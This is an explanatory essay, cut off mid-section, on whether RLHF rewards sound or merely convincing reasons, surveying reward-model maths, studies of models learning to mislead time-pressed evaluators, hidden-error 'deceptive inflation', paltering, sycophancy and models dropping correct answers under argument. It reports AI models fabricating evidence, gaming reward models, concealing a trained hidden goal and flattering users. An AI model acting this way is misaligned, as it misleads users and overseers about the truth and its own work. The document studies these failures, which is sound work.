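# Whether RLHF-trained models can justify their outputs, and what debate adds

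## What would it take for a language model to justify an answer?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard step in making a chat assistant, trains a language model to produce replies people prefer. Assistants trained this way can give reasons for almost anything they output. Those reasons may support the answer, or they may only make it easier to accept, and a reader often cannot tell which from the reply alone. In debate, two AI debaters argue against each other before a judge and earn a reward for winning. This procedure is one attempt to show whether the reasons support the answer.

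Asked to add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, correctly answers 95. Asked how it got there, it describes the schoolbook method: add the 6 and the 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. This explanation gives a good reason to believe the sum is 95, since anyone can check the steps, but it appears to be a false account of how the model reached the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that researchers traced the model's computation and found parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that works out its last digit. Their method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, so the picture may be incomplete. But Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models and proposed a procedure that also differs from column addition,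 in which the model represents each number on a helix and combines the helices.

When a user asks a model for a sum, a false explanation of the answer does little harm, because the user can check the answer without it. If the question is about a drug interaction or a contract clause, the explanation will look just as assured, but the user will have little else to go on. Its value then depends on what training has taught the model to write when someone asks it why.

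### What RLHF rewards

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training method that textbooks still start from. The OpenAI team hired 40 contractors to write examples of good replies, then trained GPT-3, which had previously been trained only to continue text, to imitate those examples. The contractors then ranked several of the resulting model's replies to each of some 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two replies people would prefer. In the last stage, which used no human ratings, the language model generated replies to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

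The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Call that number *r(x, y)*, where *x* is the prompt and *y* the reply. A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model turns the scores of two replies into the probability that a rater prefers one, *y*₁, to the other, *y*₂:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

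If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives it about 95%. Training the reward model adjusts *r* to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

Only the gap between the scores counts. Add ten points to every reply to a prompt and no probability changes, so the scale has no mark on it that means "true", or even "good enough". When both replies are wrong, the rater still picks one, and its score rises relative to the other. (Some developers let raters declare a tie, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, but a tie between two wrong answers says nothing about their being wrong.)

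The language model, written π, then trains towards this objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The left-hand term is the average score of the model's replies. The right-hand term is a penalty for drifting from π_ref, the model as it stood before this stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty. In practice, as *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) explains, developers subtract the penalty directly from the reward, so the more a reply's probability has risen above its level under π_ref, the more points it loses.

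The objective has an exact solution, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives in one line:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The ideal trained model is the old model with each reply made more or less likely according to its score. Suppose the old model gives a sound answer and a slick but wrong one equally often, and the slick one scores one point higher, which means the reward model predicts that 73% of raters would choose it. With β at 0.5, the ideal trained model gives the slick answer about seven times as often as the sound one. With β at 0.1, it gives the slick answer about 22,000 times as often, even though the predicted majority among raters is still only 73%.

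Training can still favour accurate replies. Raters may approve of them because they are accurate, and the old model may already lean towards them because it learned from text that is accurate more often than not. But the penalty favours whatever the old model favoured, including its mistakes. The score depends only on the prompt and the reply, so two models that give the same reasons in reply to the same prompt get the same score, even if only one of them used those reasons. The objective has no measure of truth or of the quality of a reason other than somebody's approval.

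OpenAI (2022) attributed ChatGPT's plausible but wrong answers partly to the fact that "during RL training, there's currently no source of truth", and its wordiness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. John Schulman, who worked on InstructGPT (the model Ouyang and colleagues trained) and ChatGPT, told The Decoder that RLHF relied on "what's convincing, what sounds right".

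Approval has some connection to accuracy. On tasks where the reply should contain only what the given text contains, so that raters can check it against the source, Ouyang and colleagues found invented material in 21% of InstructGPT's replies, against 41% for GPT-3. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, are more doubtful about the general case because much of the purpose of a reward model is to reduce the need for human input, which leaves people fewer chances to notice factual errors. These positions are compatible if approval tracks accuracy about as well as the raters can check, as it should, and it is least informative on the questions where people most want help.

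*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) calls the reward "at best a proxy objective". Two recurring failures, reward hacking and sycophancy, come from the gap between the reward and the intended goal. Reward hacking is raising the reward by exploiting its errors, without doing the task better. A mild case is padding a reply because raters like length. In a more serious case, Anthropic deliberately trained a variant of its model Claude to pursue a hidden goal, appeasing the biases of reward models, and found that the variant tended not to disclose the goal when asked directly. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. If raters enjoy agreement, a reward model will learn to score it highly, and an assistant can then raise its reward by arguing for whatever the user already believes.

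### Rewards from AI judges and automatic checks

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers have looked for substitutes. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge supplies the preferences. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues describe a typical arrangement in which the judge receives a text, two summaries of it and some instructions, and its continuation of "Preferred Summary=" becomes the label. They cite an estimate that this costs a tenth as much as using human raters. Training still rewards approval, but the approval now comes from a model, which can state falsehoods with confidence and may favor fluent arguments for much the same reasons people do.

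Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a larger departure because the reward comes from an automatic check instead of anyone's opinion. The check might be whether a number matches the known solution or whether a program passes its tests. This makes correctness part of the objective, but usually not the reasoning, because most checks cover only the final answer. Muddled working that ends in the right number gets the same reward as a clean derivation. Formal proofs are an exception, since a program checks every step. Many questions that people ask an assistant, such as those about law, history or what to do, can't be checked automatically.

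Developers in 2026 train models with a mixture of these methods. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert treats RLHF as one part of a longer process, used after supervised training on example replies and alongside RLVR. Developers also choose the balance of human and AI feedback in this process. The methods have also become harder to tell apart. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, note that developers now have AI judges score answers against rubrics, which are written criteria for a good answer, and use the scores as rewards in fields where no automatic check exists.

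When a current model gives poor reasons, the cause may be RLHF, another training stage, or the text the model learned from. Anthropic's guess about the addition case doesn't involve approval. It is that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic directly, with no such examples to copy. Attributing a trait to RLHF requires comparing the same model before and after that stage, which is possible in few studies of commercial models. Lambert credits preference training largely with style, meaning the warmth and polish of a reply. That is some reason to think RLHF has more effect on how persuasive an assistant's reasons sound than on whether they are good, though it is far from proof.

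### Explaining an answer and justifying it

The reply about carrying the 1 is a poor explanation but a good justification. An explanation is an account of what caused an output, while a justification consists of reasons which, if true, support the output as correct or right. Lawyers and philosophers have long disagreed about how the two are related. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) treats explanation as part of justification, because justifying a decision means identifying the factors that led to it and adding why it was right. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) separates the two. On its account, explaining an action requires the reasons that moved the agent (motivating reasons), while justifying it requires reasons that count in favour of the action (normative reasons), whether or not anybody acted on them.

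Their example of a motivating reason without a normative one is a man called John, who suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and gives blood because the transfusion service will test it for him. This fully explains what he did but does not justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor and put no one else at risk. In the reverse case, an appeal judge reviewing a trial decision takes the written reasons as given and looks for legal errors in them. She may privately believe that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, leans towards the police, but short of something like a bribe, this has no bearing on the review. If the stated reasons are sound, the decision stands, even if something else led the trial judge to it.

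Babic and colleagues' division seems more useful for language models, because the view that any justification must include an explanation implies that the model has not justified its answer of 95. That is an odd thing to say about a calculation that a schoolchild can check. Still, neither group offers much hope that a model will justify itself. Babic and colleagues doubt that anyone can or should automate justification, because no amount of descriptive data can settle which ethical principle should take priority. This objection has force for their main example, kidney waiting lists, but less for factual questions, where whether a reason supports an answer doesn't depend on who wrote it.

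Wasserman Rozen and colleagues raise a worry that carries over more directly. The law makes officials give reasons because the duty changes how they decide. A judge who must publish her reasoning, and who cares how colleagues and higher courts will judge it, takes more care and avoids rulings she could not defend. Giving reasons also serves due process, respects the people involved, and lends authority to whoever decides. A system that predicts first and explains afterwards is under no such pressure, so they think machine explanations perform only the last of these functions well, by making decisions easier to accept. The argument dates from 2023 and fits less neatly now that many models write out their reasoning before they answer, since that text can affect the answer. But the basic worry remains, and it closely resembles the worry about RLHF, that reasons can win acceptance without constraining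 whoever gives them. Debate can be seen as an attempt to restore that constraint by rewarding an opponent for finding flaws.

Reliabilists, by contrast, do not require reasons at all. On their view, which Marchal and colleagues take up, a system's outputs can be justified even if it understands nothing, provided that it reliably gives true answers. People trust calculators on this basis. But a user cannot tell from a system's average accuracy whether a particular answer is wrong, and measuring that accuracy requires questions whose answers somebody already knows.

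### Three tests of a stated reason

The experimental literature has no single measure of justification. Most of the relevant studies bear on one of three questions, each a test that a model's reasons can pass or fail.

A model passes the objection test if it stands by its reasons against bad objections and revises them in response to good ones. Someone who understood why the sum was 95 would not drop that answer as soon as the user insisted on 85, as a sycophantic model does, or keep it after the user pointed out that the second number was 69, as a stubborn model does.

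A model's reasons are faithful if they match what determined its answer. Researchers can't test this from the reply alone, so they have to change something in the prompt and see whether the answer and the reasons change together, or examine the computation itself, as Anthropic did with the sum.

The judge test measures whether a model's reasons help a judge, either a person or another model, tell right answers from wrong ones. It compares how often the judge reaches the correct verdict with and without the reasons.

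A model can pass any one of these tests and fail another. The explanation about carrying digits helps a judge and would survive any objection to the arithmetic, but it is unfaithful. A complete and accurate description of the model's parallel paths would be faithful, but almost nobody could use it to check a sum. A correct proof may withstand every objection an expert can raise and still not help a judge who cannot tell it from a bogus proof of the same length. A judge can also learn a good deal from a model's reasons if they tend to turn vague when its answer is wrong, even if the same model abandons its right answers as soon as someone seems displeased.

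Approval, which RLHF measures, looks most like the judge test, but the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 70 of them right. A judge who sees only the answers accepts 56 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones, which makes 74 correct verdicts. When the model adds persuasive reasons to every answer, the judge accepts 67 of the right ones and 27 of the wrong ones. The number of accepted answers rises from 68 to 94, so a reward based on approval would rise substantially, but the number of correct verdicts falls to 70.

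## Does training on human approval reward good reasons or convincing ones?

Suppose a model can write its answers in a plain or a polished style, and half of its answers are right in either style. Raters approve 90% of the right answers in both styles. They approve 40% of the wrong answers written plainly and 70% of the polished ones, because polished reasons sound better. Overall approval is then 65% for the plain style and 80% for the polished style, so RLHF will favour polish while accuracy stays at 50%.

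The model could gain the same 15 points in the plain style by raising its accuracy from 50% to 80%, but that is usually much harder than changing how its wrong answers read. Polish also lowers the reward for accuracy, because correcting a wrong answer raises its chance of approval by 50 points in the plain style but by only 20 in the polished one.

These results depend heavily on how often raters approve polished wrong answers. If they approved only 40% of them, polish would not increase a model's approval. If they approved 90%, the same rate as for right answers, a polished model would gain nothing by being accurate. The rate for real raters is presumably somewhere in between, and it would take experiments to measure it.

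### Evaluators with three minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in two tasks. The first used questions from QuALITY about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The team reduced each question to two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The second used programming problems from APPS. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average.

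The team trained the reading model separately with two reward models. One learned from people's ratings of arguments for answers to such questions. The other, more general, learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies to their own prompts. For programming, the team rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

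People then judged the outputs without knowing whether they came from the model before or after training. The 35 readers had the passage and three minutes per question. The 10 programmers, all students, had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Training set-up | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs accepted |
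|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, readers were wrong on more than half of the two-option questions. Readers used their full three minutes before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so lack of effort doesn't explain this.

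The reading model made up evidence even before training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant, and an argument could start by defending one option and end by defending the other. After training, the invented evidence fitted the answer, the argument defended one option throughout, and the errors in its causal reasoning were harder to spot. Careful readers look for consistency and relevant evidence, so the training had taught the model to imitate the signs of a good justification.

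The programs changed in a similar way. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators stopped trying to follow the code and relied on their own tests. One program from the trained model passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its code was clear enough for evaluators to find the error easily.

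For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models with true correctness as the reward. Accuracy rose, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less. But this reward did little to improve the reading model's arguments, which were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure.

### What the reward models could not see

Other researchers later examined this experiment's code and found that the reward for the reading task could hardly have depended on the truth. The reward models scored the argument without seeing the passage it was about. The model in training received only the first 482 tokens of the passage, about a tenth of the average length. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compare the cut passages with the full ones, and it judged that 88.6% of those in the training set no longer contained enough to settle the question. In most cases,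 then, the model could only guess and make the guess sound good. As with the invented model whose raters approve right and wrong answers equally often, being right would hardly have raised its reward.

The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged dense code, which is partly why the programs were hard to judge.

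The critics re-ran one of the three set-ups, the reading task with the general reward model. With the original code, the reward again rose during training while accuracy slipped. They then gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model in training, which required a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, because Llama 2 could not take in such long texts. They also had the model reason before answering, and told the reward model to score answers for correctness. With these changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, reversing the original finding for this set-up, where the model had finished at about 50%.

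In a further run, the critics kept the new model and prompts but removed the full passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text cannot fully explain the original decline. The older model or the original prompts must have contributed, and the critics did not test the two separately. But the full passages do seem to account for most of the gain in accuracy.

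The re-examination also has gaps. The critics did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so nobody knows whether people would have accepted more of the corrected model's wrong answers after training than before. A model's wrong answers can become more persuasive even as the model becomes more accurate. The critics also did not retrain the models for the other two set-ups, although the task-specific reward model had the same blind spot.

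In reply, the original team said that it had withheld the passage on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long document, and that truncating inputs is common in practice. The critics answered that the paper never mentions this choice, and that the earlier debate experiments it drew on gave judges other help, such as a tool for verifying quotations. The critics have the better case, because the paper describes its pipeline as standard, and a developer who wanted accurate answers about a document would normally let the reward model read it. The human results still show that arguments trained against a reward model that can't read the text can mislead people who can, at least when they are in a hurry, but these results are poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads anyone. The critics do accept that optimising for approval gives a model some incentive to mislead.

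### When evaluators see only part of the work

There is also a mathematical argument for that incentive. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, consider an evaluator who sees only some of what an AI system did, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whatever seems best on that belief. Call the true average value of the system's behaviour *J*, and the value it appears to have *J*_obs. If *E*⁺ is the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the behaviour, and *E*⁻ the average amount by which the evaluator underestimates it, then

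$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^{+} - E^{-}$$

RLHF on such feedback maximises *J*_obs, the apparent value. The system can increase it by doing better work, but also by raising the overestimate or lowering the underestimate. The paper defines two failures that can result. In deceptive inflation, both the overestimate and the apparent value rise. In overjustification, the underestimate falls, but the true value falls too, because the system has given up something worthwhile to make its work visible. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

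The main theorem compares the behaviour that looks best with the behaviour that is best. If neither is best on the other's measure, the best-looking behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This is because it has a higher *J*_obs and a lower *J* than the truly best behaviour, so its *J*_obs − *J* must be larger. By the equation above, this requires a larger *E*⁺ or a smaller *E*⁻.

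Both failures appear in a small example about installing software, where the evaluator sees only a log. In the first version, the assistant can suppress error messages so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. If the evaluator tends to assume that a silent log means nothing went wrong, training rewards the assistant for hiding errors. In the second version, a successful installation is silent by default, but the assistant can print a long report that the evaluator would rather not read. If the evaluator suspects that silence means the assistant skipped the job, training rewards the assistant for printing the report. Telling raters to be more sceptical may therefore only replace the first failure with the second.

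Training on human approval can reward false or unnecessary reasons. Raters who trust citations without opening them reward a model for inventing them. If they doubt every short answer, they reward pages of supporting detail that the user did not need, though all of it may be true.

The theorem holds under idealised conditions. What happened must fully determine what the evaluator sees, there must be enough comparisons to learn the apparent value exactly, and the evaluator's choices must fit the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to what the evaluator believes. The theorem does not establish how large the failures are, and it does not apply where the best-looking behaviour is actually the best. Lang and colleagues extend the result to direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alternative that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model.

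One remedy is to build the evaluator's beliefs into the learning process. In simulations of the software example, this recovered the best behaviour in three cases out of four. Outside a simulation, a developer would need to know how each rater interprets what they cannot see. Even then, the feedback sometimes fits several goals, and pursuing the wrong one could do a lot of harm.

### Claims that lose touch with the truth

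A model that makes persuasive false claims might have come to believe them, or it might now make claims without regard to whether they are true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called the second kind of speech bullshit. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure it in *Machine Bullshit* by comparing two small Llama models before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction.

In the main test, the model is a shopping assistant. A user wants a product with a certain feature, such as 5G, but can see only the prices. The assistant can see the cheapest item's product data, which may confirm the feature, rule it out or leave it unspecified. Before RLHF, Llama-3-8b claimed that the item had the feature in 20.9% of cases where the data left it unspecified and 11.8% of cases where the data ruled it out. After RLHF, it made the claim in 84.5% and 67.9% of those cases, respectively.

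To see whether the model had merely become confused, the team asked it multiple-choice questions about the same facts and took the probability it gave to "true" as its belief, *p*. They then correlated *p* with what the model claimed, *y*, which is 1 if it asserted the statement and 0 if it denied it:

$$\text{Bullshit Index} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

An index near 0 means that claims depend closely on beliefs, as they do even for a consistent liar, who always asserts the opposite of what it believes. An index near 1 means that claims depend little on beliefs. RLHF raised the index by about 0.29. The model seems to have kept most of its information about the products but used it less in deciding what to tell the user.

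More than 80% of replies earned the top satisfaction rating after training, considerably more than before. Paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, also became more frequent, and its estimated harm to users, measured by how good their purchases were, rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale. Paltering is a particular problem for justification because a user can check every reason, find each one true, and still be misled by what the model left out.

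The effect was much smaller on a wider set of assistant roles and on political questions, where the four kinds of bullshit that the study tracked rose by roughly 4% to 10%. The shopping test is close to a worst case, since the user can check only the price. The results on false claims are firmer than those on style, because people asked to label paltering and similar faults agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. However, the AI judge that did most of the labelling matched their majority view 70% to 90% of the time. Liang and colleagues also found that commercial models from 2024 used more paltering and empty rhetoric when made to reason before replying, so more reasoning does not necessarily make the reasons a model gives more honest.

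### Where sycophancy comes from

People usually attribute sycophancy to raters who like agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when reward models learn this preference and when training amplifies it. When a user is wrong, the original model's possible replies can be divided into those that agree and those that correct. Light training increases sycophancy on that prompt if the agreeing replies have the higher average reward, and reduces it if the correcting ones do. Under heavier training, a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can increase sycophancy even if the correcting replies have the higher average. A model that already knows the answer and almost never agrees with the mistake will change little, because training has hardly any agreement to amplify.

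They then had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of many factual questions from mistaken users, and scored the replies with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When they generated many ordinary replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased on those prompts and decreased on the rest. The same reward model can therefore make an assistant more sycophantic on some questions and more truthful on others. *EvalSafetyGap*, a 2026 survey, also concludes from this work that the direction of the shift depends on bias in the comparison data.

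*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured that bias in three collections of human preferences. For each pair of replies, it compared how far the preferred reply and the other one validated the user's claim. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was more validating minus the share in which it was less validating, in percentage points, so a positive number means that raters leaned towards validation.

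| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie. Much of the preference for validation also occurs where the user is right. This counts against the idea that people reward flattery in general. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters clearly favoured replies that endorsed invalid moral claims. Those voters were judging replies to their own prompts, which Shapira and colleagues had conjectured would make rewards more sycophantic, since people who hold a mistaken belief may mark down the reply that corrects it. In HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset, crowdworkers only imagined having written the request, and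 in Community Alignment, annotators from five countries judged replies in a project about differing values. The pattern for invalid moral claims fits the conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to settle it.

A weak preference can still have a large effect once a model is trained on it, and a reward model trained on mostly valid claims may learn to reward agreement in general. Some sycophancy, however, arises without any human approval. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose training stages are all public, dropped a correct answer when a user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% after DPO and stayed near that level through the RLVR stage that followed.

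In about half of the DPO data, a large model had written every preferred reply and a very small one every rejected reply, on the theory that the student would learn from the difference in quality. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 examples contained a factual correction by the user, and none showed the model giving in. But the large model was about 22 times as sycophantic as the small one, and when the researchers swapped the two models' roles, the student's sycophancy rate fell to 0.6%. Apparently the student had learned a general difference between the two models from data in which no single example showed it. The official data for another open model, Tülu 3, slightly reduced sycophancy, so this effect is not inevitable.

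AI judges can also make inappropriate agreement worse. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose written criteria stressed values such as empathy, inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher than with criteria that played those values down. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the question, without any training, raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average across 14 models. An assistant's flattery therefore doesn't always come from raters, or even from RLHF.

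### How much depends on checking

Training on human approval creates an incentive to be convincing whenever raters accept some wrong answers and more convincing reasons get more of them accepted. This is true even if raters are careful and models have no bad intentions. The strength of the incentive depends on how well raters can check the answers. In the corrected reading experiment, training with a reward model that could see the passage taught the model to answer correctly, while training with one that couldn't see it taught the model almost nothing about the task. Raters also need enough time to check. The human readers in the original experiment had the passage too, but three minutes was too little time to use it properly.

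There is no good estimate of the effect in today's commercial assistants. The models trained in these studies had at most about 8 billion parameters, and developers now combine human approval with automatic checks and other rewards. The most useful next experiment would be to repeat the test with human evaluators on a model whose reward model had access to the evidence, and count how many of its wrong answers people accept before and after training.

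## Can a model defend a correct answer against a bad argument?

A tutor can check whether a student understands a correct answer by arguing for a wrong one. A student who understands the problem will find the flaw in the argument, or at least hold firm, while one who has only memorised the answer may give it up. Researchers have tried this on language models since 2023. Models may also give way because training on approval can favour agreement. The early experiments covered only half of the objection test, whether models withstand bad objections. Later ones also tested whether models accept good ones.

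### ChatGPT in 2023

*Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (Wang, Yue and Sun, 2023) appears to be the first systematic test of this kind. Earlier researchers had challenged chatbots in conversation, but they improvised the challenges. The 2023 paper mainly tested the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI has long since replaced, so its results are now historical.

The team had ChatGPT solve each problem step by step, kept only the problems it got right, and then had it write a wrong solution to each. A second copy of ChatGPT received the wrong solution and played a user who believed it. The model and the simulated user presented their solutions, argued for two more rounds and tried to settle on an answer. The model failed if the two agreed on a wrong answer, and passed if they agreed on the right one or did not agree. The team ran each problem twice, once with the model speaking first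 and once with the user first.

The simulated user did not know the right answer, as a precaution against the Clever Hans effect. The effect is named after an early twentieth-century horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The horse was watching its questioner, who grew tense as the taps approached the right number, and it did much worse when the questioner didn't know the answer. A user who knows the truth can give a chatbot similar cues, for instance by objecting only when it is wrong, and the model could then correct its mistakes without understanding them.

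On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, ChatGPT failed to defend its correct answer in 36.0% of conversations where it spoke first and 12.3% of those where the user did. It failed in at least one of the two speaking orders on 41.6% of the problems it had solved. On the other benchmarks, this share ranged from 22.8% for a set of commonsense questions to 95.9% for a task about following directions.

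A model that reached the right answer by luck would struggle to defend it. To check for this, Wang and colleagues sampled nine more solutions to each problem. On the GSM8K problems where all nine were correct, ChatGPT still failed to defend its answer 35.1% of the time, which shows that uncertainty about the answer explains only a small part of the failures. They also asked ChatGPT to judge the user's solution before the conversation began. It recognized 64% of the wrong GSM8K solutions as wrong, but still failed to defend its own answer on 37.4% of the problems where it had done so.

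The researchers read 30 of the failed GSM8K conversations. In half of them, ChatGPT apologised and accepted the user's claim straight away. In nine, it argued about details, such as how to round the wrong answer, and missed the serious error. In the other six, it misunderstood what the user had said. Only the immediate apologies look like plain deference. In the rest, ChatGPT seems not to have understood the problem well enough to defend its answer.

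The study does not show that RLHF caused any of this, because it did not compare the model with a version without RLHF. Wang and colleagues guessed that trainers had taught the model to apologise for mistakes it could not recognise, so it learned to apologise whenever a conversation looked like one in which it had been wrong. Testing this guess requires comparing training stages, as Blank and colleagues later did when they found that an open model dropped more correct answers after DPO. Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on a smaller scale, and it failed less often than ChatGPT but still at a considerable rate.

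### Arguments without a user

When a user argues for a wrong answer, a model may respond to the argument or to the fact that somebody disagrees. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of the argument, using 2,052 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. After a model answered correctly, it read a model-written argument of one to ten sentences for a wrong option. The prompt said only that this reasoning supported another choice. In a second version, the prompt added that the model being tested had written the argument itself in an earlier session.

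| Model | Right answers dropped, anonymous argument | Right answers dropped, argument attributed to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17.5% | 20.3% |

Models can therefore abandon correct answers even when there is no user to please. Larger models gave way less often within the Qwen family, but this pattern did not hold across families. Llama 3.3 70B gave way almost twice as often as the much smaller Qwen3.5 9B. When models challenged one another, which model was being challenged explained 77% of the variation in results, while which model wrote the argument explained only 12%. Every model was more likely to accept an argument when told that it had written the argument itself, although that is no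 reason to think the argument sound.

The rate also varied by subject. Averaged over the models, it ran from 20.9% in elementary mathematics to 80.8% in moral disputes, where a plausible case for another option is easier to write and the official answer may itself be open to question. Nikeghbal and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning modes, so some models may do better in normal use than the table shows. The models that were hardest to mislead also tended to write the most misleading arguments, which complicates any procedure in which two AI debaters argue before a judge. When the researchers picked the most effective wrong argument for each question, GPT-5.1 had written 24.4% of them, more than any other model.

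### Arguments against knowing anything

Some challenges attack the model's right to hold any answer, without arguing for a particular wrong one. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) used such challenges against five facts that a model should be very reluctant to give up: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is not flat, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, and that Barcelona is not the capital of Spain. The study tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro.

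The user gave no evidence against the facts in these conversations. In some, the user appealed to friendship and asked the model to trust them over its training data. In others, the user got the model to concede that it could not independently check its own reasoning, and then argued that it therefore could not reject the false claim. The older models usually gave in within three to eight turns. Several of the newer ones resisted the appeals to friendship, but every model eventually gave in to some sequence of challenges on every fact.

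This may be less serious than it sounds. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgement in any run. The results therefore show that models can fail in this way, but not how often they do. The researchers also did not test people with the same script. Still, the sceptical argument is bad and easy to answer. A person can admit that they cannot refute a sceptic and go on believing that the Earth is round.

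*Beyond Social Pressure*, by Au and Noronha (2026), reports how often models retreat from a position when given a philosophical challenge. Its benchmark, PPT-Bench, has 90 items on factual, ethical, safety and social questions and on the model's description of itself. For each item, a model first accepts or rejects a position, then is given an argument that nothing can be known, that values have no basis, that its reasoning has no authority, or that it has no lasting self. GPT-4o, an older model, compared the two replies and judged that Nemotron 3 Super, an Nvidia model with 120 billion parameters, retreated at least partly on 23.3% of items, and Ministral 8B on 86.7%. DeepSeek V3.1 retreated on 45.6% of all items but on 77.3% of those that attacked its authority to reason.

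Most of these retreats were partial, and no model completely abandoned its position on more than 12.2% of items. The labels are also uncertain. The judge agreed with a human annotator on whether the model had retreated at all in 77.6% of cases, and two humans agreed with each other in 70%. Some retreats may also have been reasonable. One item prompts a model to affirm that avoiding harm is a stable value of its own, then presents the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that such a value is a story told after the fact. A thoughtful reply might concede something to that argument. The benchmark measures how easily a model changes its position, which is a fault only when the argument is bad.

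### When a model should change its answer

A model could get a perfect score on all these tests by never changing its answers, even the wrong ones. A fair test therefore has to include cases where the model should change its answer.

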